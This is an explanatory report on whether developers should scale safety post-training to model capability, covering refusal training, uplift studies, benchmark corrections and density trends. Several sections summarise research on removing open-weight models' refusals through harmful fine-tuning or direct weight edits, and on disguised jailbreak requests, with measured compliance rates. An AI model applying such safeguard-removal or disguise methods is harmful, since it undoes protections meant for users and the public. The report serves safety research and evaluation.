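# Should safety post-training effort scale with a model's capability?

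## What safety post-training involves and what a capability tier is

Safety post-training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests and to answer sensitive ones safely. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and it runs alongside training in following instructions, holding a conversation and writing code. Developers also test their models before release. In red-teaming, for instance, testers try to make a model behave harmfully so that the developer can find and fix the failures. All of this takes staff, expert time and computing, and developers can now devote these resources to a wide range of models, from ones that run on a phone to frontier systems, the most capable of their day.

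A capability tier is a class of models grouped by what they can do, rather than by how many parameters they have (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) or how much computing went into them. Measuring what models can do is a separate problem. Tiers can be rough. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts models by whether they are ahead of, level with or well below the best commercial systems. Small models, meaning language models of up to about 8 billion parameters that can run on a phone or laptop, are mostly in the lower tiers, though not by definition. The question for this report is whether a developer that releases two models, one much less capable than the other, may do less to make the weaker one safe, and which kinds of safety work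 it may reduce.

### How a chat model is made

Most developers publish little about their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published nearly everything for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their training history therefore shows where safety examples are added. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), followed by two shorter stages, one rich in math and code and the other in long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a dangerous question, the model may continue with an answer.

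The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with good answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The mix for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for ordinary chat, held about 2.15 million prompts, of which about 110,000 (5 percent) came from safety datasets. Refusals alone make poor safety data, because a model could learn to refuse anything short that begins with "write" or "explain". *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, therefore added short harmless requests that kept the wording of harmful ones where possible, since otherwise "the safety data pairs short task requests almost only with refusals".

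Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt and pushes the model toward the better one. For safety, the better answer is usually a refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* sampled three answers to each harmful prompt from the model being trained and made a pair wherever they included both a refusal and an unsafe reply. Safety prompts made up about 26,700 of the 260,000 in Olmo 3 Instruct's preference set, or 10 percent.

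The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks, receives scores and is adjusted to favor the responses that scored well. Developers use it mostly for math, code and other work with checkable answers, but they can also use it for safety. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes safety reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model with only 6,700 training samples for its ordinary mode and 13,700 for its reasoning mode.

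*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers at different stages of its training. On one set of harmful requests, the rate was 39.0 percent for the base model, 3.0 percent after instruction tuning, and 3.9 percent for the finished chat model. On a second set, the rates were 35.4, 4.8 and 9.8 percent. The improvement came with instruction tuning, and later training reversed some of it. The comparison can't show that the safety examples caused the improvement, because the stages also differ in everything else they contain.

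### Four kinds of effort

"Effort" covers at least four kinds of work, and a developer can turn each one up or down separately.

Safety training data is the easiest to reuse. The Olmo team used nearly the same set of safety prompts to instruction-tune both its reasoning models, about 89,600 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 86,200 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The same data still takes more computing on a larger model. In pretraining, each GPU (the chip that does the training) processed 7,700 tokens a second on the smaller Olmo and 1,960 on the larger. Even so, the cost is modest. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, and that post-training of every kind took nine of those days. If cost followed the number of prompts, which it does only loosely, safety examples would account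 for around 1 percent of the total. That total excludes salaries and the production of synthetic training examples, which took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on an older chip for all post-training of the Olmo 3 family, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

The labor in safety post-training goes into finding which training examples are missing. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft did this for its small Phi-3 models. Microsoft collected data, trained the models, ran benchmarks, and gave the best candidates to an independent red team, then used the red team's findings to create the next batch of data. After several rounds of this, the models' harmful responses to the red team's prompts had fallen by 75 percent on average.

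Red-teaming takes skilled people and, increasingly, computing. Microsoft's testers played two characters, a casual user who asks outright and a more determined one who knows the common tricks. Red-teaming at the frontier is done on a larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,700 hours of human red-teaming against a single protective system at Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts its automated search for weaknesses at more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours. Meta trained its 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, which are on paper about three times as fast as A100s. A search as large as OpenAI's on a model of that size would therefore use more than half as much computing as training the model.

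Tests for dangerous capabilities assess how a model could help someone cause serious harm, typically through biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Developers use the results to decide how much protection the model needs; the tests themselves don't change it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three methods: automated tests, red-teaming by subject experts, and trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model. Automated tests are cheap to run, but writing them can require experts. One virology test consists of 322 questions by PhD-level virologists. Trials cost the most because the developer must recruit and supervise participants and give them enough time to succeed or fail.

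The remaining kind of work is building safeguards outside the model. The main example is a filter, a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It uses additional computing in every conversation. An earlier Anthropic filter system added 23 percent to the computing needed to serve the model and blocked 0.38 percent of real traffic, counting both correct and mistaken blocks. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the blocked share to 0.05 percent with a design that uses one-fortieth of the computing of the single-filter version they started from. A filter that is small next to a frontier model can still be as large as a small model it guards. The lighter filter Meta recommends for phones and similar devices has 1 billion parameters, as many as the smallest model it would guard.

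### Uplift, open weights and why release is final

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the other tools that person has. Much testing omits this comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-teaming exercises stop as soon as harmful text appears, and that reports on them rarely include what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. A weak model may produce alarming instructions that are wrong or that any search engine would supply, and a red team will still log a failure, so even an accurate log doesn't measure uplift.

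How much a developer can rely on each kind of effort depends on how it releases the model. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers and never have the model itself. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters (weights) of an open-weight model. Most small models that people run on their own machines are open-weight. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four types: removing dangerous knowledge from the model, training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and controlling who gets access. The last two fail for open-weight models because they require the developer to control how users reach the model. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but users don't have to run it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a shared research agenda, calls such filters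 trivial to disable and concludes that tests of open-weight models must cover versions modified to cause harm.

The developer also cannot take an open-weight model back after release. Copies sit on private disks and other companies' servers, which the developer cannot reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that released weights "cannot be recalled". When a closed model has a flaw, the developer can fix it once for every user. For an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a new version, and Tse and colleagues note that such updates work only where the people building on the model adopt them. The developer therefore has to do any safety work on open weights before release.

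Current testing mostly does not reflect this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria designed for open release. One family met all four, and most met none.

### Three rates for one model

Published results on refusals consist of a few percentages that are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 requests. Fifty are harmless, though some sound alarming, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer. Thirty are plainly harmful. The other twenty are harmful requests that the tester has disguised.

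| Kind of request | Number | Answered helpfully | Declined | Answered with unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 50 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmful, plain | 30 | 0 | 27 | 3 |
| Harmful, disguised | 20 | 0 | 11 | 9 |

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, here 4 of 50, or 8 percent. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with unsafe content, here 3 of the 30 plain requests, or 10 percent. The attack success rate is the share of all harmful test requests, plain or disguised, that get a harmful answer, here 12 of 50, or 24 percent. When a test contains no disguised requests, the attack success rate and the harmful compliance rate are equal.

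The attack success rate depends heavily on the mix of plain and disguised requests. If the tester had used ten plain requests and forty disguised ones, the same model would have scored 38 percent. Figures from different tests are therefore hard to compare, even when they have the same name. A model that declined everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but an over-refusal rate of 100 percent, so either figure alone can make a bad model look good.

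Evaluations also differ in what they count as a harmful answer, and the difference matters most for weak models. A grader who looks only for willingness will mark a garbled recipe as a success for the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it scores at least half as well for detail as one from a model with no safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues measure willingness and knowledge separately, then multiply the two to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. A model that complies with 80 percent of dangerous requests and answers 30 percent of the related knowledge questions correctly would score 0.24, as would a model with the two percentages reversed. Refusal training reduces willingness but leaves knowledge mostly unchanged.

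### Equal, proportional, or a floor with additions

One answer is to give every model the same effort. A reply that encourages someone to hurt themselves is harmful however capable the model is. Weak models also tend to run on phones and laptops with no filter, no monitoring and no way to issue a recall, so their safety training may be the only protection their users get. A single standard also works without anyone having to judge a model's tier correctly. Meta took roughly this approach to refusal training when it gave its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models "the same set of safety mitigations as in Llama 3".

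The second answer is that effort should be proportional to a model's tier. Helping someone cause the gravest harms, such as by building a biological weapon, takes knowledge and skill, and a model that lacks them can't help even if it never refuses. Few experts can test for such harms, so testing a model that could not help an attacker leaves them less time for one that might. Safety tuning can also make a model less useful, with little benefit where there is little danger to prevent. On this view, a developer should match effort to what a model can do, with almost none for the least capable models. Tse and colleagues lean toward this view on testing, asking only for "lighter-touch measures" for open-weight releases well below the frontier, and OpenAI adapted its GPT-5.6 safeguards to each model's capability profile.

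The third answer is to give every released model baseline safety tuning, whatever its tier, and to add further work as capability rises. The baseline is relatively inexpensive because developers can reuse existing safety examples, and instruction tuning seems to deliver most of the benefit in one step. Expert red-teaming, human trials and large filter systems are expensive every time, and they guard against harms that only stronger models can do much to advance. A baseline also helps when a developer has underrated a model or someone else later improves it. Tse and colleagues' framework requires "baseline safety practices" even for models in its lowest-risk zone, which are cleared for full open release.

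## The argument that less capable models need less safety work

The case for proportional effort rests on claims about where harm comes from and what it costs to prevent. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. The harm from an answer depends on whether the model complies and on what the answer adds to what the person could already do.
2. Small models add little.
3. Safety effort is limited and costly.
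4. Developers should therefore put it where it prevents the most harm, which means into their most capable models.

Company policies already tend to reflect this argument. A November 2025 update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports that at least 12 companies have frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test and control its most capable models. It also notes that many of these frameworks do not link a capability to the harm it could cause. The argument depends on that link, and the evidence for it is much stronger for some harms than for others.

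### Compliance and what an answer adds

The expected harm from a model's answers is, almost by definition, *n* × *c* × *u*, where *n* is the number of harmful requests people send, *c* is the share the model complies with, and *u* is the harm each compliant answer adds. Refusal training lowers *c*, and removing dangerous knowledge lowers *u*. By this measure, a model that always refuses is as safe as one that knows nothing useful, so a developer might skip refusal training for a model with a very low *u*.

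Multiplying averages this way works only if compliance and knowledge vary independently. If a model refused exactly the questions it could answer well, the product would overstate the danger. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that two models of about 8 billion parameters had about the same quiz accuracy on questions they tended to refuse as on questions they would answer.

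Open release gives the developer less control over *c*, because anyone can modify the model afterwards. Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced person could get out of it. By that standard, the case for doing less safety work on a small open model depends almost entirely on *u* being low.

It also has to be low enough to offset a larger *n*. Running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing and expertise, as Tse and colleagues point out, so their risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A model that runs on a laptop doesn't require those resources.

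### What the Safety Gap Toolkit measured

In the Safety Gap Toolkit, which the research organization FAR.AI released in July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues measured compliance and knowledge in Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. For compliance, they gave each model 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks, and had another model judge the replies. For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), nearly 4,000 four-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects. A model's effective dangerous capability is its compliance rate multiplied by its accuracy on WMDP. The safety gap is how much higher that product is for a model without its safeguards than for the model as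 released.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured each model as released and after up to four kinds of modification. Three of these were fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples. One set held a few dozen harmful requests with compliant answers, and stood for a deliberate attacker. The other two held 50 and 1,000 examples with only safe answers, and stood for an ordinary developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The fourth modification was a direct edit to the model's weights that suppresses refusal without any further training. The biology results, in percent, were:

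| Model | Quiz accuracy as released | Compliance as released | After harmful examples | After 50 safe examples | After 1,000 safe examples | After direct edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57 | 2 | 58 | 34 | 26 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 3 | 70 | 64 | 66 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 0 | 73 | 74 | 86 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83 | 39 | 81 | 65 | 70 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 18 | 78 | 77 | 66 | 99 |
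| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 3 | 80 | 60 | 77 | no result |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51 | 74 | 51 | 66 | 59 | no result |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67 | 75 | 79 | 62 | 78 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75 | 43 | 98 | 94 | 91 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 81 | 20 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84 | 21 | 92 | 97 | 94 | 98 |

The direct edit failed on the smallest Qwen model. The largest Llama model was too big for the toolkit's removal tools to handle on a machine with eight GPUs, so Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed version separately.

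Knowledge rises steadily with model size. Dombrowski and colleagues put biology accuracy at about 55 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and about 85 percent for the 405-billion one, and none of the modifications changed the Llama scores by more than a few points. But most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests (the two 70-billion models were the exceptions), and without safeguards the rate rose to as much as 95 percent according to the toolkit's summary, or a little higher for some of the edited models. The safety gap therefore widens with scale. The direct edit raised effective dangerous capability from 0.01 to 0.38 for the 1-billion Llama and from 0.15 to 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B.

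The Qwen results complicate this argument. As released, the two smallest Qwen models complied with about three-quarters of the biological weapons questions, and the 72-billion-parameter model with about a fifth. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, also as released, scored 0.50 on effective dangerous capability, against 0.18 for the 72-billion one. The smaller model's safety gap was only about 0.10, because there was little safety training to remove. A narrow gap can therefore mean either that a model has little dangerous knowledge or that its developer did little to train it to refuse.

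Fine-tuning also damaged small models more than large ones. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the answer quality of the 1-billion-parameter Llama fell from 80 to 58 percent after training on the harmful examples, while that of the 405-billion-parameter model fell from 97 to 92 percent. An attacker who fine-tunes a small model may well make it less capable. The direct edit, however, did not lower the small Llama's score, which was 81 percent afterward.

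Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families and say that more would be needed to show that the pattern is general. They also warn that the product may overestimate the danger when a model is worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the quiz.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose the smallest and largest Llama models both comply with 95 percent of requests and differ only in knowledge. Multiplying compliance by knowledge gives a danger score of 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 for the smallest and 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 for the largest. By this measure, the largest model is only about one and a half times as dangerous despite having 405 times as many parameters, which weakens the case for scaling safety effort with capability.

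Random guessing, though, gets a quarter of four-choice questions right on average. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (score − 0.25)/0.75. This makes *k* 40 percent for a score of 55 percent and 80 percent for a score of 85 percent. The products become 0.38 and 0.76, so the large model is now twice as dangerous as the small one. The correction lowers the weaker model's score more because more of that score came from lucky guesses.

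The 95 percent is hypothetical at both sizes. The highest compliance that Dombrowski and colleagues measured was 67 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and 80 percent for the 405-billion one, which gives corrected products of 0.28 and 0.64. The edited 8-billion Llama also comes to 0.64. It matches the largest model partly because the largest model never underwent the direct edit, but Llama 3.3 70B, which did, reaches only 0.75. Most of the increase happens between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, among models that can run on a phone or laptop, so the claim that small models add little is much safer for a 1-billion model than for an 8-billion one.

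Even the corrected figures probably make weak models look more capable than they are. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three larger models the answer options from the biology quiz without the questions, and the models still picked the right option 50 to 55 percent of the time. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right without seeing them. With those 405 excluded, the accuracy of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained fell from 53 to 43 percent, which removes about a third of its lead over random guessing. One shortcut is to pick the longest option, which is correct in 42 percent of the biology questions, according to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024).

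If we expect a model that knows no biology to score 42 percent, the two products fall to 0.21 and 0.70, and the large model is more than three times as dangerous as the small one. The results in the other subjects are similar. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 40 percent in chemistry and 36 percent in cybersecurity, not far above chance, while the 405-billion-parameter model scored 73 and 62 percent.

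### From quiz scores to real help

Even with these corrections, quiz accuracy doesn't measure uplift. Each question lists the right answer among four options, and recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. Many of the facts can also be found with a web search, so a model can score well without giving anyone new information. And knowing most of the steps isn't enough to complete a real project.

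That last difference favors the argument for scaling. Suppose a task has ten steps, each needing a correct answer from the model, and the user can't spot mistakes. A model that is right 80 percent of the time will get all ten steps right about once in nine attempts, if its errors are independent. A model that is right 40 percent of the time will do so about once in ten thousand. The true difference would be smaller, since real users can check some answers and try again, but doubling a model's knowledge can still much more than double the help it gives with a long task.

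Experiments with people are a better guide. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult computer-based biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some had only the internet, while others also had leading models from the first half of 2025. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

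Models of the same generation helped far less in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report an eight-week randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

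The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five without (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. On single tasks, the group with models usually did somewhat better, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further before they failed, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

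If the best models of mid-2025 gave novices at most a modest benefit, a model that knew less biology would probably have given no more. So the claim that small models add little to novices' laboratory work looks sound for any model less capable than those.

The trial supports this less firmly than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested beginners, who often couldn't tell when a model was wrong. Someone with training might get more from the same answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The result also applies only to the models available at the time. Small models improve, and a new one may have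 as much biological knowledge as the large models in the trial did.

### Added compared with what?

The idea that only additional harm counts has been used before, in the debate over open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called this marginal risk, which they defined as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. At the time, studies were reporting that open models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet, and that a study that ignored this could not show that the models had increased the risk.

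Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing a threat. An analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defenses already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how easily new defenses could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found the analysis incomplete in six.

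They reached opposite conclusions about their own two examples. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They made this judgment conditional on the balance between attack and defense not changing dramatically as models improved. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexualized images of real people made without their consent. Image editing software had existed for decades, but open image models made the abuse much easier for unskilled people, and many of those models could run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

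The second example concerns image models, but it is a problem for any general claim that small models add little. How much a model adds depends on the harm and on what the user could already do. A weak model may be enough for a harm that takes little skill.

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. A developer could compare a new small model with a web search, with the best closed model, or with the small models other developers have already released. The last comparison will nearly always make the new model look harmless. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that this comparison could let total risk grow exponentially, as each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines and warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which absolute risk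 rises undetected. For example, ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 5 percent raise it by 63 percent in total. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have moved the threshold for release.

Using a fixed baseline or stating the increase in absolute terms avoids this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates the value of absolute terms by noting that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. The same applies to uplift, since a model that makes success 1.4 times as likely adds two percentage points if 5 percent of people would have succeeded without it, and twenty if half would have.

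### Where effort prevents the most harm

The laboratory trial is good evidence that safety effort is scarce. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours of paid time, and the trial also required a laboratory, materials and staff. It produced an estimate with a wide margin of error. No developer could run such a trial for every small model it releases, so the case for saving human trials for the most capable models is very strong.

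That scarcity mostly doesn't apply to refusal training, because its examples are so easy to reuse.

The argument's last step is also flawed, because more safety work could prevent more harm in a less dangerous model. The benefit depends on how far the work lowers compliance, which depends on how high compliance was to begin with. The toolkit's figures allow a rough comparison. If Alibaba had lowered the compliance of its 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen from 75 percent to the smallest Llama's 2 percent, the model's effective dangerous capability would have fallen by 0.49, without the correction for guessing. Lowering the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's compliance from 21 percent to the largest Llama's 3 percent would have produced a reduction of only 0.15. With the correction, the reductions are 0.41 and 0.14, so the small model's is still about three times as large.

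This comparison treats a correct answer to a harmful request as equally harmful whichever model gives it. The conclusion reverses if a correct answer from the large model does more than about three times as much harm as one from the small model. That seems likely for biological weapons, because the work is long and a mostly reliable helper is far more useful than an unreliable one. There is no reason to expect such a difference for a reply that encourages someone to hurt themselves. The argument for proportional effort is therefore much stronger for harms that take expertise.

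The calculation also covers only people who use the models as released. A determined user can usually remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its usefulness to that person then depends on the knowledge the model contains. Tse and colleagues accordingly tie pre-release evaluation to how a model compares with the closed frontier. They recommend the most intensive testing, with outside audits and continued monitoring, for models beyond that frontier, and a standard set of tests for models level with it. For models well below it, they consider simplified evaluation and self-governance by developers and their communities sufficient.

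### Stronger models and more ways to be misled

A separate argument for scaling safety work with capability concerns how many ways a model can be misled, rather than how much harm its answers can do. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed "safety-capability parity", the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Pretraining covers a much wider range of material than safety training does. As a model improves, it can interpret more kinds of request, including unusual or disguised ones that its safety training included no examples of refusing. Someone might therefore use each new ability to mislead it.

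Wei and colleagues drew on tests of three models from early 2023: GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some disguised requests that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 because the weaker model could not interpret them. This was their main evidence that certain weaknesses appear only at scale. They also argued that an outside filter won't block a disguised request it can't interpret, even if the model behind it can.

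The results for GPT-3.5 don't show that weak models are safe, however. Several simpler kinds of disguise worked better on it than on GPT-4. On each of the three models, every one of the 32 harmful requests in the main test set succeeded with at least one disguise. An attacker needs only one that works, so having fewer kinds of weakness than GPT-4 did not protect GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success without grading its quality, so their figures don't show how useful the weaker model's answers were.

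From the toolkit's results, Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that refusal improves with scale just as capability does, because the effective dangerous capability of the original models stayed roughly constant with size. If refusal improved by itself, stronger models would need no extra safety work. But in the detailed biology results, it improves with size only in the Qwen family. Compliance among the Llama models was between 0 and 3 percent at every size except 70 billion parameters, where it was much higher. The results also don't show how much safety training each model received, so the larger Qwen models may refuse better because the developer put in more effort, because they are better at recognizing harmful requests, or both.

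The toolkit also tested compliance with plain requests, whereas Wei and colleagues were concerned with disguised ones. As models get larger, they can become better at refusing requests they recognize as harmful while also becoming able to follow requests in more kinds of disguise.

Later evidence suggests that safety does not reliably keep up with capability. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) tested a range of frontier models and found that newly released models' safety scores gradually declined on cyber offense, persuasion and manipulation, and collusion. New models are not always more capable, so this evidence is indirect, but it gives developers little reason to expect that refusal will keep up without deliberate effort as models grow.

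Parity is a reason to do more safety work on strong models, particularly on red-teaming and filters, because testers have to find disguises for harmful requests that only a strong model can follow. It is a weaker reason to do almost nothing for weak models. A weak model understands fewer disguises, so a developer has fewer to find and train against, but some of the simplest disguises were the ones that most easily misled GPT-3.5.

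## Why parameter count is a poor measure of tier

A developer that wants to do less safety work on less capable models must first decide which models those are. Parameter count is the easiest measure, because the developer chooses it before training and anyone can check it on a published model. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOP), also reflects how much data the model trained on. Benchmark scores and tests of uplift in a specific domain, such as biology, measure capability more directly, but the developer can't run either until the model exists, and good uplift tests are expensive.

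### Where each measure goes wrong

The research organization Epoch AI has collected scores on two common benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of very hard science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro is a broader exam with up to ten. Some of the scores, in percent, are:

| Model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 1.8 trillion (estimate) | 31 | no result |
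| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 billion | 18 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | undisclosed | 60 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62 | 74 |
| EXAONE-Deep 7.8B | March 2025 | 8 billion | 63 | no result |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61 | 74 |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4 billion | 61 | 52 |

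EXAONE-Deep scored twice as high as GPT-4 on the science questions, although it has less than a two-hundredth as many parameters and would rank far below GPT-4 on that measure. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 50 percent for EXAONE-Deep and about 8 percent for GPT-4. Part of the difference is that EXAONE-Deep, unlike GPT-4, reasons at length before it answers.

Training compute misclassifies the same pair. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10^25, according to an estimate in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Training compute is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly 35 times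 as many as Olmo 3 had in pretraining. In practice, small models stay below the threshold regardless of their capabilities.

Compute is also a poor measure of what later training adds. DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a stronger model's outputs, and the result scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 percent for Alibaba's own chat version. Such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so neither size nor compute distinguishes the two models.

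Benchmark scores measure capability, but they can conflict. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond but trails it by 25 points on MMLU-Pro, where it is close to Claude 2.1, a 2023 model that scored 50. A developer that relied on GPQA Diamond alone would place Hunyuan much too high. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely than others to be optimized for specific benchmarks.

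General benchmarks can also place a model in much too low a tier if it is strong in one risky domain and weak everywhere else. An extreme case is MelGAN, a speech generator with fewer than 10 million parameters that can't answer a science question. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) describes a study in which people recognized synthetic speech from MelGAN and similar lightweight models only about 60 percent of the time, which makes these models good enough for voice fraud. Among language models, *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui et al., 2026) found that StarCore, a model fine-tuned on security data, beat larger general models at assessing code, network traffic and system logs. These are defensive tasks, so the result doesn't show that StarCore would be good at attacks, but it does show that specialized training can put a smaller model ahead in one domain. The paper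 also argues that security performance peaks at an intermediate model size, but the evidence for such a general law is thin because the comparison covers only twelve models, which differ in much besides size.

Uplift tests would catch a specialized model if the developer tested the right domain. Puri cites an experiment in which open models of only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. A developer that tested such a model only for help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons might well put it in the lowest tier. Even in the right domain, an uplift test can miss a real effect, as the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models may have done.

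### How fast small models improve

Even if parameter count were a good measure today, it would not remain one for long. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much capability developers get from each parameter. They trained a series of small reference models, then used these and some larger open models to estimate how scores rise with size. This let them estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's score. A model's capability density is that number divided by its actual parameter count, so an 8-billion-parameter model that performs like a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

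Across 29 open base models and five benchmarks, the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. The version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold in a year. Puri found a similar drop among more than 5,000 models on a public leaderboard, where the size needed for an average score of 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

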